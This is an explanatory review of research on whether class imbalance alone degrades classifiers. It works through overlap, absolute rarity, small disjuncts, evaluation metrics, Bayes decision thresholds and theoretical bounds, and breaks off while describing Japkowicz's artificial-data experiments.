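# Does class imbalance harm classifiers by itself? The evidence on class overlap, label noise and small disjuncts

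## What does it mean to blame class imbalance for a classifier's failures?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign new examples to classes. In many classification tasks, one class is rare, such as fraudulent calls, failing machines or sick patients. Training data for these tasks show class imbalance, meaning that one class has many more examples than another, and classifiers trained on them often miss much of the rare class. People usually blame the imbalance itself. Since about 2000, a number of researchers have doubted this explanation, partly because standard methods do well on some heavily imbalanced data sets.

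The thyroid data set Sick is a common example of class imbalance. Quinlan's *sick* (2014), the copy on the data repository OpenML, holds 3,772 patient records, of which 231, or 6.12%, belong to the class "sick". A classifier that called every patient healthy would therefore have an error rate of 6.12%. Quinlan's *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5* (1996) reports an error rate of 1.34%, or about 51 mistakes, for C4.5, a program that learns decision trees (cascades of tests on one feature at a time), with default settings and no tuning. Even if all 51 mistakes were missed sick patients, the trees would still have identified 180 of the 231.

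Classifiers do much worse on other data sets with similar skew. Weiss and Provost (2003), in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, ran C4.5 on 26 data sets, including five in which the rarer class makes up 8% to 10% of the examples. On those five, the trees missed 14.3% of the rare test examples in Pendigits (handwritten digits), 24.7% in Sick-euthyroid (another thyroid set), 36.7% in Optdigits (digits again), 57.6% in Connect-4 (board positions) and 84.4% in Abalone (shellfish). Weiss and Provost had reduced the training sets by different amounts, so the amount of data each tree had may explain part of this spread. It can hardly explain the gap between Sick-euthyroid and Abalone, because by their sampling rule the Sick-euthyroid trees learned from about 220 examples, some 20 of them rare, and the Abalone trees from about 270, some 24 of them rare.

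In the same experiment, the rarer class had the higher error rate in all 26 data sets. But one of the worst results came from a nearly balanced data set called Bands, where the rarer class makes up 42.2% of the data and the trees still misclassified 69.8% of that class's examples.

### The terms, on one small data set

For example, a plot might show 2,000 pumps as dots, with vibration on the horizontal axis and temperature on the vertical axis. The maintenance log labels 1,960 of them "working" and 40 "faulty". The faulty pumps are the minority class, called the positive class in this literature, and the working pumps are the majority class. The imbalance ratio is the number of majority examples divided by the number of minority examples, here 49:1. At a ratio of 99:1, the minority class makes up 1% of the examples.

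Thirty of the 40 have worn bearings and form a loose cloud at the top right, where vibration and temperature are both high. The edge of the cloud overlaps a group of working pumps that the operators run hard, and a dot in the strip where they meet could belong to either class. This strip is an area of class overlap, which is a region of feature space (here, the sheet of paper) where examples of both classes occur with appreciable probability. No classifier can label every pump there correctly from vibration and temperature alone, however many pumps it learns from.

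Another eight have leaking seals and form a tight cluster at the lower left. The cloud and the cluster are two subconcepts, distinct subgroups within a class that each occupy their own region. The last two dots lie deep among the working pumps because a technician ticked the wrong box. They are label noise, training examples with the wrong class label.

A decision tree cuts the sheet into rectangles and gives each rectangle a class. If one rectangle encloses the eight leaking seals, it is a small disjunct, meaning a rule or tree leaf that covers few training examples. Small disjuncts are part of the learned model and need not match the subconcepts in the data. The tree might cut a tiny rectangle around one of the mislabelled pumps, creating a small disjunct that matches no subconcept, or it might miss the cluster of leaking seals. A figure in Weiss's *Mining with Rarity* (2004) shows a rare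 class with five subconcepts, one of which the learned classifier misses completely.

Leaking seals also show absolute rarity, meaning that eight examples are few whatever their share of the data. Records of 200,000 pumps in the same proportions would include 800 leaking seals, but the imbalance ratio would still be 49:1.

### What counts as failure

Most of the usual measures start from the confusion matrix, which sorts a classifier's decisions on a test set into four counts.

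| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative |
|---|---|---|
| Actually positive | true positives (TP) | false negatives (FN) |
| Actually negative | false positives (FP) | true negatives (TN) |

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) compares two classifiers on 10,000 constructed test cases, of which 100 are positive. One classifier labels every case negative. The other, a screening model, finds 80 of the 100 positives and raises 495 false alarms. The table gives their results, with G-mean and AUC calculated from the same counts. The last column shows how each metric responds when the test set's class frequencies change but the classifier's accuracy on each class does not.

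| Measure | Formula | Always negative | Screening model | New class frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 0.990 | 0.949 | changes |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0 | 0.800 | fixed |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 1.000 | 0.950 | fixed |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 0.139 | changes |
| F1-score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 | 0.237 | changes |
| G-mean | √(recall × specificity) | 0 | 0.872 | fixed |
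| AUC, yes-or-no output | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 0.500 | 0.875 | fixed |

Recall is the share of true minority examples that the classifier finds, and specificity is the same quantity for the majority class. Accuracy is a weighted mean of the two. With *p* for the share of positives in the test set,

accuracy = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × specificity.

When 1% of examples are positive, recall has a weight of 0.01 in accuracy, and specificity has a weight of 0.99. A classifier that labels every example negative therefore has an accuracy of 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. This is higher than the accuracy of a model that finds 80% of the positives but mislabels more than about 0.8% of the negatives.

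Precision is the share of positive predictions that are right. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to the formula in the table. G-mean is the geometric mean of the accuracies on the two classes, so it drops to zero when a classifier never predicts one of them.

Most classifiers produce a score, often a predicted probability, and a decision threshold (usually 0.5) turns the score into a yes or no. AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. It depends on the whole ranking, so a single confusion matrix does not normally determine it. The exception is a classifier that outputs only yes or no. If its recall is *r* and its specificity is *s*, the positive example scores higher with probability *rs* and ties with probability *r*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *r*)*s*. Adding half the tie probability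 to *rs* gives (*r* + *s*)/2, the single-threshold formula in Branco, Torgo and Ribeiro (2015), *A Survey of Predictive Modelling under Imbalanced Distributions*.

The last column of the table matters for the dispute because some of the apparent damage from imbalance could come from how the metrics are calculated. Baygin and colleagues held recall at 0.800 and specificity at 0.900 and lowered the share of positives from 50% to 0.1%. Precision fell from 0.889 to 0.008 and the F1-score from 0.842 to 0.016, while accuracy rose from 0.850 to 0.900. In another scenario they repeated every negative example 99 times, and AUC stayed at 0.866. So an experimenter who increases the imbalance in both the training and test data and reports F1 will see the score collapse even if the classifier is exactly as good on each class as before.

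AUC and G-mean avoid that problem, but AUC doesn't take the classifier's threshold into account. OpenML's page for Quinlan's *sick* dataset lists naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, with an AUC of 0.92 and an error rate of 7%. That AUC is good, but the error rate is slightly higher than it would be if the classifier called everyone healthy.

### How the dispute began

The first reports of harm came from applications. Japkowicz, in *Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets* (2000), lists three in which imbalance had held back standard methods: spotting oil spills in satellite radar images, detecting fraudulent telephone calls, and monitoring helicopter gearboxes for faults in flight. By Weiss's count, 41 of the 937 images in the oil-spill data contained slicks. The ratio is about 22:1, but there are only 41 positive examples, so the data illustrate absolute rarity as much as imbalance.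 Japkowicz objected that the early studies showed harm in particular domains without asking whether imbalance always does harm.

Japkowicz wrote the paper for a workshop in Austin, Texas, on 31 July 2000, part of that year's AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. The workshop page, AAAI's *Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets* (2000), lists Japkowicz, Rob Holte, Charles Ling and Stan Matwin as organisers. Provost, in *Machine Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets 101*, asked the participants when the problem is "simply an artifact of easily rectified design choices". According to Japkowicz and Holte, in *Workshop Report*, the participants distinguished the problem of small samples from that of imbalance, and gave much of their attention to how to evaluate classifiers on imbalanced data. Japkowicz also presented the first controlled experiments, in which a neural network was insensitive to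 imbalance on the simplest artificial problems.

In *A Study of the Behavior of Several Methods for Balancing Machine Learning Training Data* (2004), Batista, Prati and Monard wrote that researchers seemed to agree that imbalance was the major obstacle, but cited the Sick data set as a counterexample. They ran C4.5 on fifteen two-class problems and plotted AUC against the imbalance ratio. Two of the most skewed problems, Letter-a (3.95% minority) and Nursery (2.55%), had AUCs of 0.996 and 0.998. Flag, with 8.76% minority, had an AUC of 0.45, which is worse than random guessing. They concluded that the problem comes from having too few minority examples together with complications such as class overlap.

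The plot is suggestive, but fifteen points from one learning program are limited evidence. Flag has 194 examples, about 17 of them positive. Its AUC rose to 0.77 when Batista and colleagues left the trees unpruned (pruning cuts back branches that seem to add little), but the standard deviation across test folds was then 0.27. Letter-a can be cited both for and against blaming imbalance, because Weiss and Provost also ran C4.5 on it, and their trees missed 41.5% of its minority examples. The two results do not contradict each other, since one is an AUC from trees trained on about 18,000 examples and the other is an error rate at a fixed threshold from trees trained on about 590.

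Both views still appear in the literature. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, open by stating that imbalance significantly degrades performance. *A Survey on Small Sample Imbalance Problem* (2025) cites work that ranks noise as the most damaging factor, ahead of overlap and imbalance. A critical review, *On the joint effect of class imbalance and overlap* (2022), reports that the common conclusion from overlap experiments is that imbalance alone cannot be responsible for poor performance. It also notes that several of these experiments tested only one classifier or a few closely related ones.

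### Three readings of "imbalance alone is not to blame"

That conclusion can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may leave the others untouched.

**Imbalance is not sufficient for harm.** The Sick data set is heavily skewed, yet a standard method finds most of its minority class. That one counterexample is enough to prove the claim, but the claim is weak, because imbalance could still be the largest cause of failure across data sets in general.

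**Imbalance does harm only in combination with another factor.** Testing this claim requires an experiment that varies both factors, for instance class ratios of 1:1, 9:1 and 99:1 with no, some and heavy overlap. If the claim is true, performance should stay level across the ratios when the classes do not overlap and fall with skew when they do. If performance also falls with skew at zero overlap, the claim is false. If it falls by the same amount at every degree of overlap, the effects of the two factors add rather than interact.

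On this reading, imbalance is still a cause, but there is no unique way to say how much of the damage is due to overlap, just as one cannot say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. *When Data Quality Issues Collide* (2025), a study of models that predict which parts of a program contain bugs, is broadly consistent with this. Imbalance and overlap each lowered performance for most models, but naive Bayes still performed well under high imbalance when the features had little noise. Performance began to suffer at about 0.20 for overlap and 0.65 to 0.70 for imbalance. These thresholds are on different scales, so they do not show that overlap has the stronger effect.

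**Imbalance does harm by producing another factor.** The other factor is then a mediator, a link in the causal chain between imbalance and errors. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) attributes a view of this kind to Taeho Jo and Japkowicz, who held that class imbalance gives rise to small disjuncts, which cause the errors. To support this view, a study would have to show that more skew produces more small disjuncts, and that skew makes no difference among classifiers with equally many of them. Weiss and Provost found a correlation relevant to the first link. Leaves that predicted the minority class covered 8.8 training examples on average, against 27.4 for leaves that predicted the majority. If the mediation view is right, imbalance causes errors indirectly, and a remedy could work on either the class frequencies or the disjuncts.

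The mediator that experimenters most easily overlook is absolute rarity, meaning a small number of minority examples. If a training set of 10,000 examples goes from a ratio of 1:1 to 99:1, the minority class shrinks from 5,000 examples to 100, and a drop in performance could come from the ratio or from the small number. An experimenter can separate the two by holding the minority class at 100 examples and raising the majority from 100 to 900 to 9,900. If minority recall stays level, the small number caused the drop in the first comparison. If recall falls, the ratio has an effect that the small number cannot explain. Even that effect need not be a failure of learning, because where the classes overlap, the rule that makes the fewest errors also misclassifies a larger share of minority examples as they become rarer.

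## What should a change in class frequencies do, by probability theory alone?

Suppose that someone knows exactly how the features are distributed within each class, so that there is nothing to learn. Let *f*₁(*x*) be the density of the minority class at the point *x*, which measures how common the feature value *x* is among minority examples, and let *f*₀(*x*) be the same for the majority. Let π₁ and π₀ be the class priors, the probabilities that an example belongs to each class before anyone has seen its features. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an example at *x* belongs to the minority:

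P(minority | *x*) = π₁*f*₁(*x*) / [π₁*f*₁(*x*) + π₀*f*₀(*x*)].

Dividing this by the matching expression for the majority cancels the denominators and leaves

P(minority | *x*) / P(majority | *x*) = [*f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*)] × [π₁ / π₀].

The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the features point to the minority class, and it does not depend on the class frequencies. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) calls this property "prior invariance". If only the class frequencies change, every example's posterior odds are multiplied by the same factor.

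The Bayes classifier makes the fewest expected errors by choosing the more probable class at every point. It therefore predicts the minority class wherever the likelihood ratio exceeds π₀/π₁, the imbalance ratio of the population. At 1:1, it predicts the minority class if a point's features are even slightly more common in that class than in the majority, but at 99:1 they must be more than 99 times as common.

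If the classes do not overlap, the likelihood ratio is infinite wherever minority examples occur and zero wherever majority examples occur. Any positive, finite threshold separates these two values, so the Bayes classifier makes no errors at any class prior. If the classes overlap, some points have likelihood ratios between 1 and 99. The Bayes classifier assigns these points to the minority when the classes are balanced and to the majority at 99:1, so the boundary moves into the region that was assigned to the minority.

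### Two bell curves

The size of this effect is easy to calculate when there is one feature and each class follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with variance 1. Put the majority mean at 0 and the minority mean at *d*. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

ln[*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)] = *x*²/2 − (*x* − *d*)²/2 = *dx* − *d*²/2.

Setting this equal to ln(π₀/π₁) gives the cut-off above which the Bayes classifier predicts the minority:

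*x** = *d*/2 + ln(π₀/π₁)/*d*.

With balanced classes, the cut-off *x** lies halfway between the means. Skew moves it towards the minority class by ln(π₀/π₁)/*d*, so a given skew moves it further when the means are close together. Recall is the share of the minority class above the cut-off, Φ(*d* − *x**), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

| Distance *d* | Recall at 1:1 | Recall at 9:1 | Recall at 99:1 | AUC at any ratio |
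|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.841 | 0.461 | 0.097 | 0.921 |
| 4 | 0.977 | 0.927 | 0.803 | 0.998 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.987 | above 0.999 |

At *d* = 6 the classes barely overlap, and a skew of 99:1 lowers recall by about one percentage point. At *d* = 2 the same skew cuts recall from 84% to 10%. Recall falls to one half when the cut-off reaches the minority mean, at ln(π₀/π₁) = *d*²/2. The ratio π₀/π₁ is then about 7:1 at *d* = 2, about 3,000:1 at *d* = 4 and about 66 million to 1 at *d* = 6. A paper in the *Proceedings of the IJCAI 2017 Workshop* (2017) also notes that imbalance can push the threshold well past the class means if the means are poorly separated.

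AUC does not depend on the class frequencies, so each row has a single value, Φ(*d*/√2).

A recall of 10% is correct if the goal is to minimise total errors. Among 10,000 examples with 1% minority and *d* = 2, the Bayes classifier misses about 90 of the 100 minority examples and raises about 5 false alarms, for about 95 errors in all. Labelling everything as majority would produce 100 errors, and moving the cut-off back to the midpoint would produce nearly 1,600. The Bayes classifier's error rate falls with skew, from 15.9% at 1:1 to 0.95% at 99:1, because there are fewer minority examples to misclassify.

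The error rate can also stay the same when the predicted probabilities improve. *Regression and other stories* (2026) describes a model of a disease that affects 1% of people. The model gives some people a probability as high as 40%, but no one reaches 50%, so its error rate is 1%, the same as for predicting "no disease" every time.

### Costs and thresholds

Someone who objects to 10% recall presumably thinks that a missed positive is worse than a false alarm. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) worked out what follows from that. If correct answers cost nothing, the cheapest policy is to predict positive whenever the probability of the positive class is at least

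*p** = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

The usual classification threshold of 0.5 is optimal for the loss that counts every error equally. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) points out that this is seldom the loss people care about when one class is rare.

One of Elkan's examples is a credit card company that must approve or refuse a transaction of *x* dollars. Refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the company, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, approving a fraudulent one costs it *x*, and approving a legitimate one earns it 0.02*x*. The company should therefore refuse when the probability of fraud is above (20 + 0.02*x*)/(40 + 1.02*x*). For a $1,000 transaction, this threshold is about 3.8%, so the company should refuse even some transactions that are very probably legitimate.

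The next table applies three thresholds to the Gaussian example with *d* = 2, again for 10,000 examples of which 100 are positive.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Probability threshold | Cut-off on *x* | Positives found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.30 | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 2.15 | 44 | 158 | 0.22 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 84 | 1,571 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the cut-off is at the midpoint, *d*/2, which restores the recall of the balanced problem. It also adds about 1,570 false alarms, and only one alarm in twenty is correct. This is worthwhile if a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, but not if it is ten times as harmful. At *d* = 6, moving the cut-off to the midpoint adds only about 13 false alarms and precision stays at 0.88, so high recall brings fewer false alarms when the classes are further apart.

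The midpoint rule always sets the probability threshold at the minority's prior, here 0.01. This maximises balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and specificity. In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, but *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* (Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2013) proves that applying a threshold chosen from the data to suitable probability estimates approaches the best possible balanced accuracy as the data grow.

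Elkan also proved that resampling can stand in for moving the threshold. Suppose that a learning program applies a threshold *p*₀ and the user wants *p**. The user should multiply the number of negative training examples by

[*p**/(1 − *p**)] × [(1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀].

For *p*₀ = 0.5 and *p** = 0.01 the factor is 1/99, which turns a 99:1 training set into a balanced one. If the distributions are known, balancing the training data and lowering the threshold therefore lead to the same decisions. Balancing also raises the predicted probabilities, so a prediction of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.01. Elkan gives a formula for converting them back, but recommends training on the data as they are and moving the threshold.

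This equivalence matters when interpreting the experiments. In *Provost on dealing with the case when one class is rare*, Provost (2001) complained that researchers had changed the class frequencies in training data without recalculating the threshold, and that this made their results questionable. Experimenters who do this change the problem the classifier solves, and may then report the difference as harm or improvement.

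Branco and colleagues define a data set as imbalanced only if the user cares more about some cases than others, those cases are scarce, and the standard evaluation criteria don't reflect that preference. By that definition, a skewed data set has no imbalance problem if the user wants the fewest total errors.

Moving the threshold works only if the learning program still produces a useful ranking. Elkan examined this for decision trees, which a program first grows and then prunes. During growth, the program chooses the feature tests that leave the purest groups. Elkan proved that one measure of purity, based on the square root of the product of the two class shares, leads to the same tests whatever the class frequencies, and expected the entropy measure in C4.5 to differ only slightly. Pruning is far more sensitive to class frequencies. When every class but one is rare, C4.5 often prunes the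 tree to a single leaf, which labels everything as the common class and gives every example the same score. No threshold can then separate the rare examples from the common ones. This may be part of why Batista and colleagues got a higher AUC on the Flag data set when they left their trees unpruned.

### When the distributions have to be learned

Real classifiers estimate the likelihood ratio from a sample, and a small sample of one class makes the estimate poor. A calculation shows how much of this effect depends on the number of minority examples and how much on the class ratio. Suppose there are 100 features, each class is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and the class means are again a distance *d* = 2 apart. The classifier averages the training examples in each class and scores new examples by their position along the line joining the two averages.

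Errors in the averages tilt this line away from the true direction. With *n*₁ minority and *n*₀ majority examples, each of the 100 coordinates of the estimated difference has an error variance of 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀. The separation between the classes along the estimated line is therefore approximately

*d*² / √[*d*² + 100(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀)].

The following table applies this formula to several training sets, with the threshold set so that both classes have the same error rate.

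| Minority examples | Majority examples | Ratio | Separation | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1:1 | 1.99 | 0.840 | 0.920 |
| 100 | 100 | 1:1 | 1.63 | 0.793 | 0.876 |
| 100 | 900 | 9:1 | 1.77 | 0.812 | 0.894 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 99:1 | 1.79 | 0.814 | 0.897 |

If the total stays at 10,000 examples and the ratio changes from 1:1 to 99:1, recall falls from 0.840 to 0.814. But among the three training sets with 100 minority examples, recall rises as the imbalance grows, because more majority examples improve the estimate of the majority's average. The loss therefore comes from having few minority examples (absolute rarity), and the extra imbalance slightly reduces it.

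Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved a similar result for logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the posterior odds as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant called the intercept. Wang let the number of minority examples, *n*₁, grow while their share of the data shrank to zero. The error in the estimated weights then shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*₁, rather than the 1/√*n* that ordinary theory gives for a sample of *n* examples. Discarding majority examples loses no precision in the limit if the remaining ones still far outnumber the minority. Duplicating minority examples adds no information and can make the estimates less precise.

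Wang's result assumes that the logistic model is correct. *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification* (Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin, 2023) does not need that assumption. It bounds how far a learned classifier can fall short of the best one in its family, on a risk that weights both classes equally. For *n* examples and a minority share *p*, the bound shrinks roughly like 1/√(*np*), where *np* is the expected number of minority examples. Earlier bounds shrank like 1/(*p*√*n*). With 10,000 examples and a 1% minority, these expressions equal 0.1 and 1. Error rates cannot exceed 1, so the earlier kind of bound gives no useful guarantee here. The new bound implies that the learned classifier approaches the best in its family at any degree of skew, provided that the number of minority examples keeps growing.

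An upper bound like this does not settle whether a better method could work well with few minority examples. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) shows that, for the broad class of problems it considers, every method has a worst case in which its excess risk is at least *n*₁^(−1/3)/600, where *n*₁ is the number of minority examples. This holds however many majority examples there are. The constant is small, but the bound falls slowly, and halving it takes eight times as many minority examples.

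Scarcity of positives also makes AUC estimates less precise. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) gives an error bound for estimates of the best attainable AUC. For a fixed number of examples, the bound is five times as wide when the minority class is 1% of the data as when it is 50%.

### Logistic regression with an endless majority

Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, studied a more extreme case, where the minority sample stays fixed and the number of majority examples, *N*, grows without limit. The intercept falls towards minus infinity like −ln *N*, as the prior odds require, but under mild conditions the feature weights converge to finite, useful values. In Owen's simplest example, the majority follows a standard Gaussian and there is a single minority example at *x* = 1. As *N* goes from 10 to 100,000, the intercept falls from −3.19 to −12.01, while the weight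 falls from 1.57 to 1.0003, close to its limit of 1. Every predicted probability approaches zero, but the ranking of cases remains, so a fraud investigator could still use it to decide which to check first.

The limiting weights depend on the minority examples only through their average. If the majority is Gaussian with mean μ₀ and covariance matrix Σ₀ (which records the spread of the features and how they vary together), the weights approach

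Σ₀⁻¹(*x̄* − μ₀),

where *x̄* is the minority average. Owen tested how well this holds at a realistic ratio, using 29,812 chemical compounds of which 608 were active, about 48:1. Replacing all 608 with a single example at their average hardly changed the ranking: the correlation between the old and new scores was 0.9999.

The result can fail in two ways. If extreme values are too common in the majority, as in a Cauchy distribution, the weight shrinks to zero. If the majority does not surround the minority average, the weight may not converge. *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (Glasserman and Li, 2021) extends the finite limit to a broad class of other linear classifiers, although their limits depend on the loss function.

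Owen's result is reassuring about skew in general but worrying for a minority class with several subconcepts. In the pump example, the worn bearings at the top right and the leaking seals at the lower left would affect the limiting weights only through their average, which may lie where there are no faulty pumps. Owen suggests fitting a separate logistic regression to each cluster.

The same formula shows that skew can damage the ranking itself. Suppose the majority has two independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. The minority has mean 1 on both, with variance 1 on the first feature and 9 on the second. The best linear score gives the first feature five times the weight of the second and has an AUC of 0.78. With unlimited balanced data, logistic regression comes very close to those weights. In Owen's limit, however, the weights do not depend on the minority's variance, so both features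 get equal weight and AUC falls to 0.72. Moving the threshold cannot recover the lost AUC, because it does not change the order of the scores.

A linear score is too simple here because the true likelihood ratio involves the square of the second feature. A model that included this square would recover the right ranking at any class prior. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (Ma, Lyu and Zhang, 2026) develops a general theory of this distinction. If the model can represent the true ordering, training on imbalanced data already aims at the best possible AUC, and at the best F1-score and balanced accuracy that any threshold can achieve. If it cannot, imbalanced data may lead to a worse ordering than balanced data would. Adding good synthetic minority examples can then improve the ranking, which threshold tuning cannot change. In the paper's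 simulations, the improvement did not grow steadily with the amount of synthetic data.

### Theory from 2025 and 2026

The results of Wang and Owen concern data with many more examples than features. When the two numbers are comparable, a linear boundary can often separate the training examples perfectly even though the classes overlap. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) analyses this situation for two Gaussian classes and a support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The machine separates the overlapping examples by fitting chance patterns in the features. The minority has few examples, so they are easy to fit this way, and the boundary ends up too close to the minority's true position. In simulations with 100 examples and 200 features, the error on the minority approached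 100% as its share approached zero.

Lyu and colleagues also derived three regimes for large, highly imbalanced problems. The regime depends on how the number of features per expected minority example compares with *s*, the distance from each class mean to the midpoint. If this ratio grows more slowly than *s*², the standard machine correctly classifies nearly all minority examples. If it grows faster than *s*² but more slowly than *s*⁴, the standard machine misclassifies nearly all of them, while a machine with a shifted boundary classifies nearly all of them correctly. If it grows faster than *s*⁴, no shift does better than guessing. Total sample size and minority share affect these conditions only through their product, the expected number of minority examples.

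The middle regime is a failure of learning. The Bayes classifier would find nearly all of the minority there too, so the goal of minimising total errors cannot explain why the machine misses it. The familiar repair still applies, because rebalancing the machine's margins changes only the intercept. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, reached a compatible conclusion for linear models with far more parameters than examples. They found that noise from majority examples dominates the weights for the minority class. Giving minority examples more weight during training has little effect once the model fits the training data perfectly, but adjusting the intercepts afterwards works well.

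The 2026 taxonomy by Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué tries to combine skew, sample size and separability in one formula. For Gaussian classes with the same covariance, it gives the minority error of the Bayes classifier as

Φ(−Δ√κ/2 + ln η/(Δ√κ)),

where η is the imbalance ratio, Δ is the distance between the class means in units of spread, and κ is the number of examples per feature. With κ = 1 this is the two-Gaussian result above. It correctly implies that minority error rises with skew and that separation protects against it.

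The paper's other claims are less secure. The Bayes classifier is computed from the true distributions, so the size of a training sample cannot affect it. Yet the formula gives a recall of 0.977 for Δ = 2, κ = 4 and balanced classes, where no classifier with equal errors on the two classes can exceed 0.841. The paper also states that the total Bayes error grows with skew, but its own formulas give the fall from 15.9% to 0.95% reported above. It defines a "catastrophic" ratio, exp(Δ²κ/2), beyond which the Bayes classifier supposedly assigns every example to the majority. But recall at that ratio is exactly one half, and the paper's table shows a mean recall of 0.33 at Δ = 2 and κ = 1 for ratios from 8 to 50, all in the "catastrophic" regime.

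Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué tested the taxonomy on a balanced genomic data set by removing more and more minority examples. Recall for logistic regression and three other parametric models fell from 0.75–0.80 to near zero by 20:1. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, still identified some minority examples at 100:1. But this design reduces the number of minority examples along with their share. In the paper's example with confusion matrices, the training set had 400 examples, so at most about four were from the minority at 100:1. The drop in recall could come from the threshold, the ratio or the shortage of examples, and these causes can't be separated using recall alone.

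### Dividing up the damage

The Gaussian example shows how to separate these causes when the distributions are known. At *d* = 2 and 99:1, the Bayes classifier misses about 90 of every 100 minority examples. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 recovers about 74 of them. If the user wants to treat the two classes equally, those 74 misses occur because the 0.5 threshold doesn't match that goal. The other 16 are due to overlap, and finding them would require better features or even more false alarms. A classifier that has to learn from 100 minority examples with 100 features misses about 3 more at the equal-error threshold because it has too little data.

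These proportions are specific to this example. With fewer minority examples or more features, lack of data would account for much more, and in the last of the three regimes described by Lyu and colleagues it accounts for everything. The same order of checks applies to real data, which means comparing AUC before recall, then adjusting the threshold, then adding minority examples while holding the ratio fixed. If AUC still falls when the majority grows and the minority sample stays the same, neither the threshold nor absolute rarity can be the reason. Probability theory then suggests that the learning method is responsible, either because its model is too simple to represent the true ordering or because, like a heavily pruned tree, it discards the ordering.

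## Do skewed classes cause harm when the classes are cleanly separated?

When two classes do not overlap, the Bayes classifier makes no errors at any class ratio. A classifier that learns the boundary from examples may still make errors, and Japkowicz (2000) ran experiments to find out when. Japkowicz and Stephen (2002) extended the work from neural networks to decision trees and support vector machines. Both papers used artificial data, so the experimenters knew that the classes were separate and every label was correct.

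### How the artificial data work

Each example has one feature, a number between 0 and 1. Japkowicz cut this range into 2^*c* equal pieces, where the complexity level *c* runs from 1 to 5, and assigned them alternately to the two classes. At *c* = 1 the lower half of the range belongs to the majority and the upper half to the minority, so the classes are "linearly separable", meaning that a single straight boundary (here, a cut at 0.5) can separate them. At *c* = 5 there are 32 pieces, so each class has 16 separate pieces, or subconcepts, and a classifier has to find 31 boundaries.

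The size level *s*, also from 1 to 5, sets the number of training examples before any imbalance at (5000/32) × 2^*s*, which is about 312, 625, 1,250, 2,500 or 5,000, spread evenly over the pieces. The imbalance level *i* then sets the fraction of examples that each minority piece keeps, 2^*i*/32, while majority pieces keep all of theirs. The ratio is therefore 16:1 at *i* = 1, then 8:1, 4:1 and 2:1, and the classes are balanced at *i* = 5. (One worked example in the 2000 paper has 79 examples in a minority piece at *i* = 2, where the paper's formula gives 20.) Five levels of each setting make 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 domains.

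Multiplying these factors gives the number of minority examples in each minority piece:

(5000/32) × (2^*s*/2^*c*) × (2^*i*/32) ≈ 4.9 × 2^(*s* + *i* − *c*).

The table shows what this means at the highest skew, 16:1.

| Domain at 16:1 | Minority pieces | Minority examples per piece | Minority examples in all | Majority examples in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, simplest (*s* = 1, *c* = 1) | 1 | 9.8 | 10 | 156 |
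| Smallest, most complex (*s* = 1, *c* = 5) | 16 | 0.6 | 10 | 156 |
| Largest, simplest (*s* = 5, *c* = 1) | 1 | 156 | 156 | 2,500 |
| Largest, most complex (*s* = 5, *c* = 5) | 16 | 9.8 | 156 | 2,500 |

Raising the complexity spreads the same minority examples over more pieces. In the smallest and most complex domain, the minority class would have had ten examples for 16 pieces, but Japkowicz rounded the counts, so each piece received one example and the real ratio was about 10:1. If Japkowicz had drawn ten examples at random, at least six pieces would have had none, leaving a classifier no examples from which to learn them. Weiss notes that most decision-tree programs label an empty branch with the most common class, so they would assign those pieces to the majority.

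Japkowicz tested on 50 examples from every piece, which gave equal numbers from each class. The error rate is therefore the mean of the two classes' error rates, and a classifier that always predicts the majority class has an error rate of 50%. The test set is the same at every imbalance level, so any rise in error must come from training.

### What happened to the networks

On each domain, Japkowicz trained a multilayer perceptron, a neural network whose units pass weighted sums of their inputs from one layer to the next. Each result is an average over five runs on freshly drawn data, with a decision threshold of 0.5. Japkowicz tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 hidden units and reported the results for whichever number did best.

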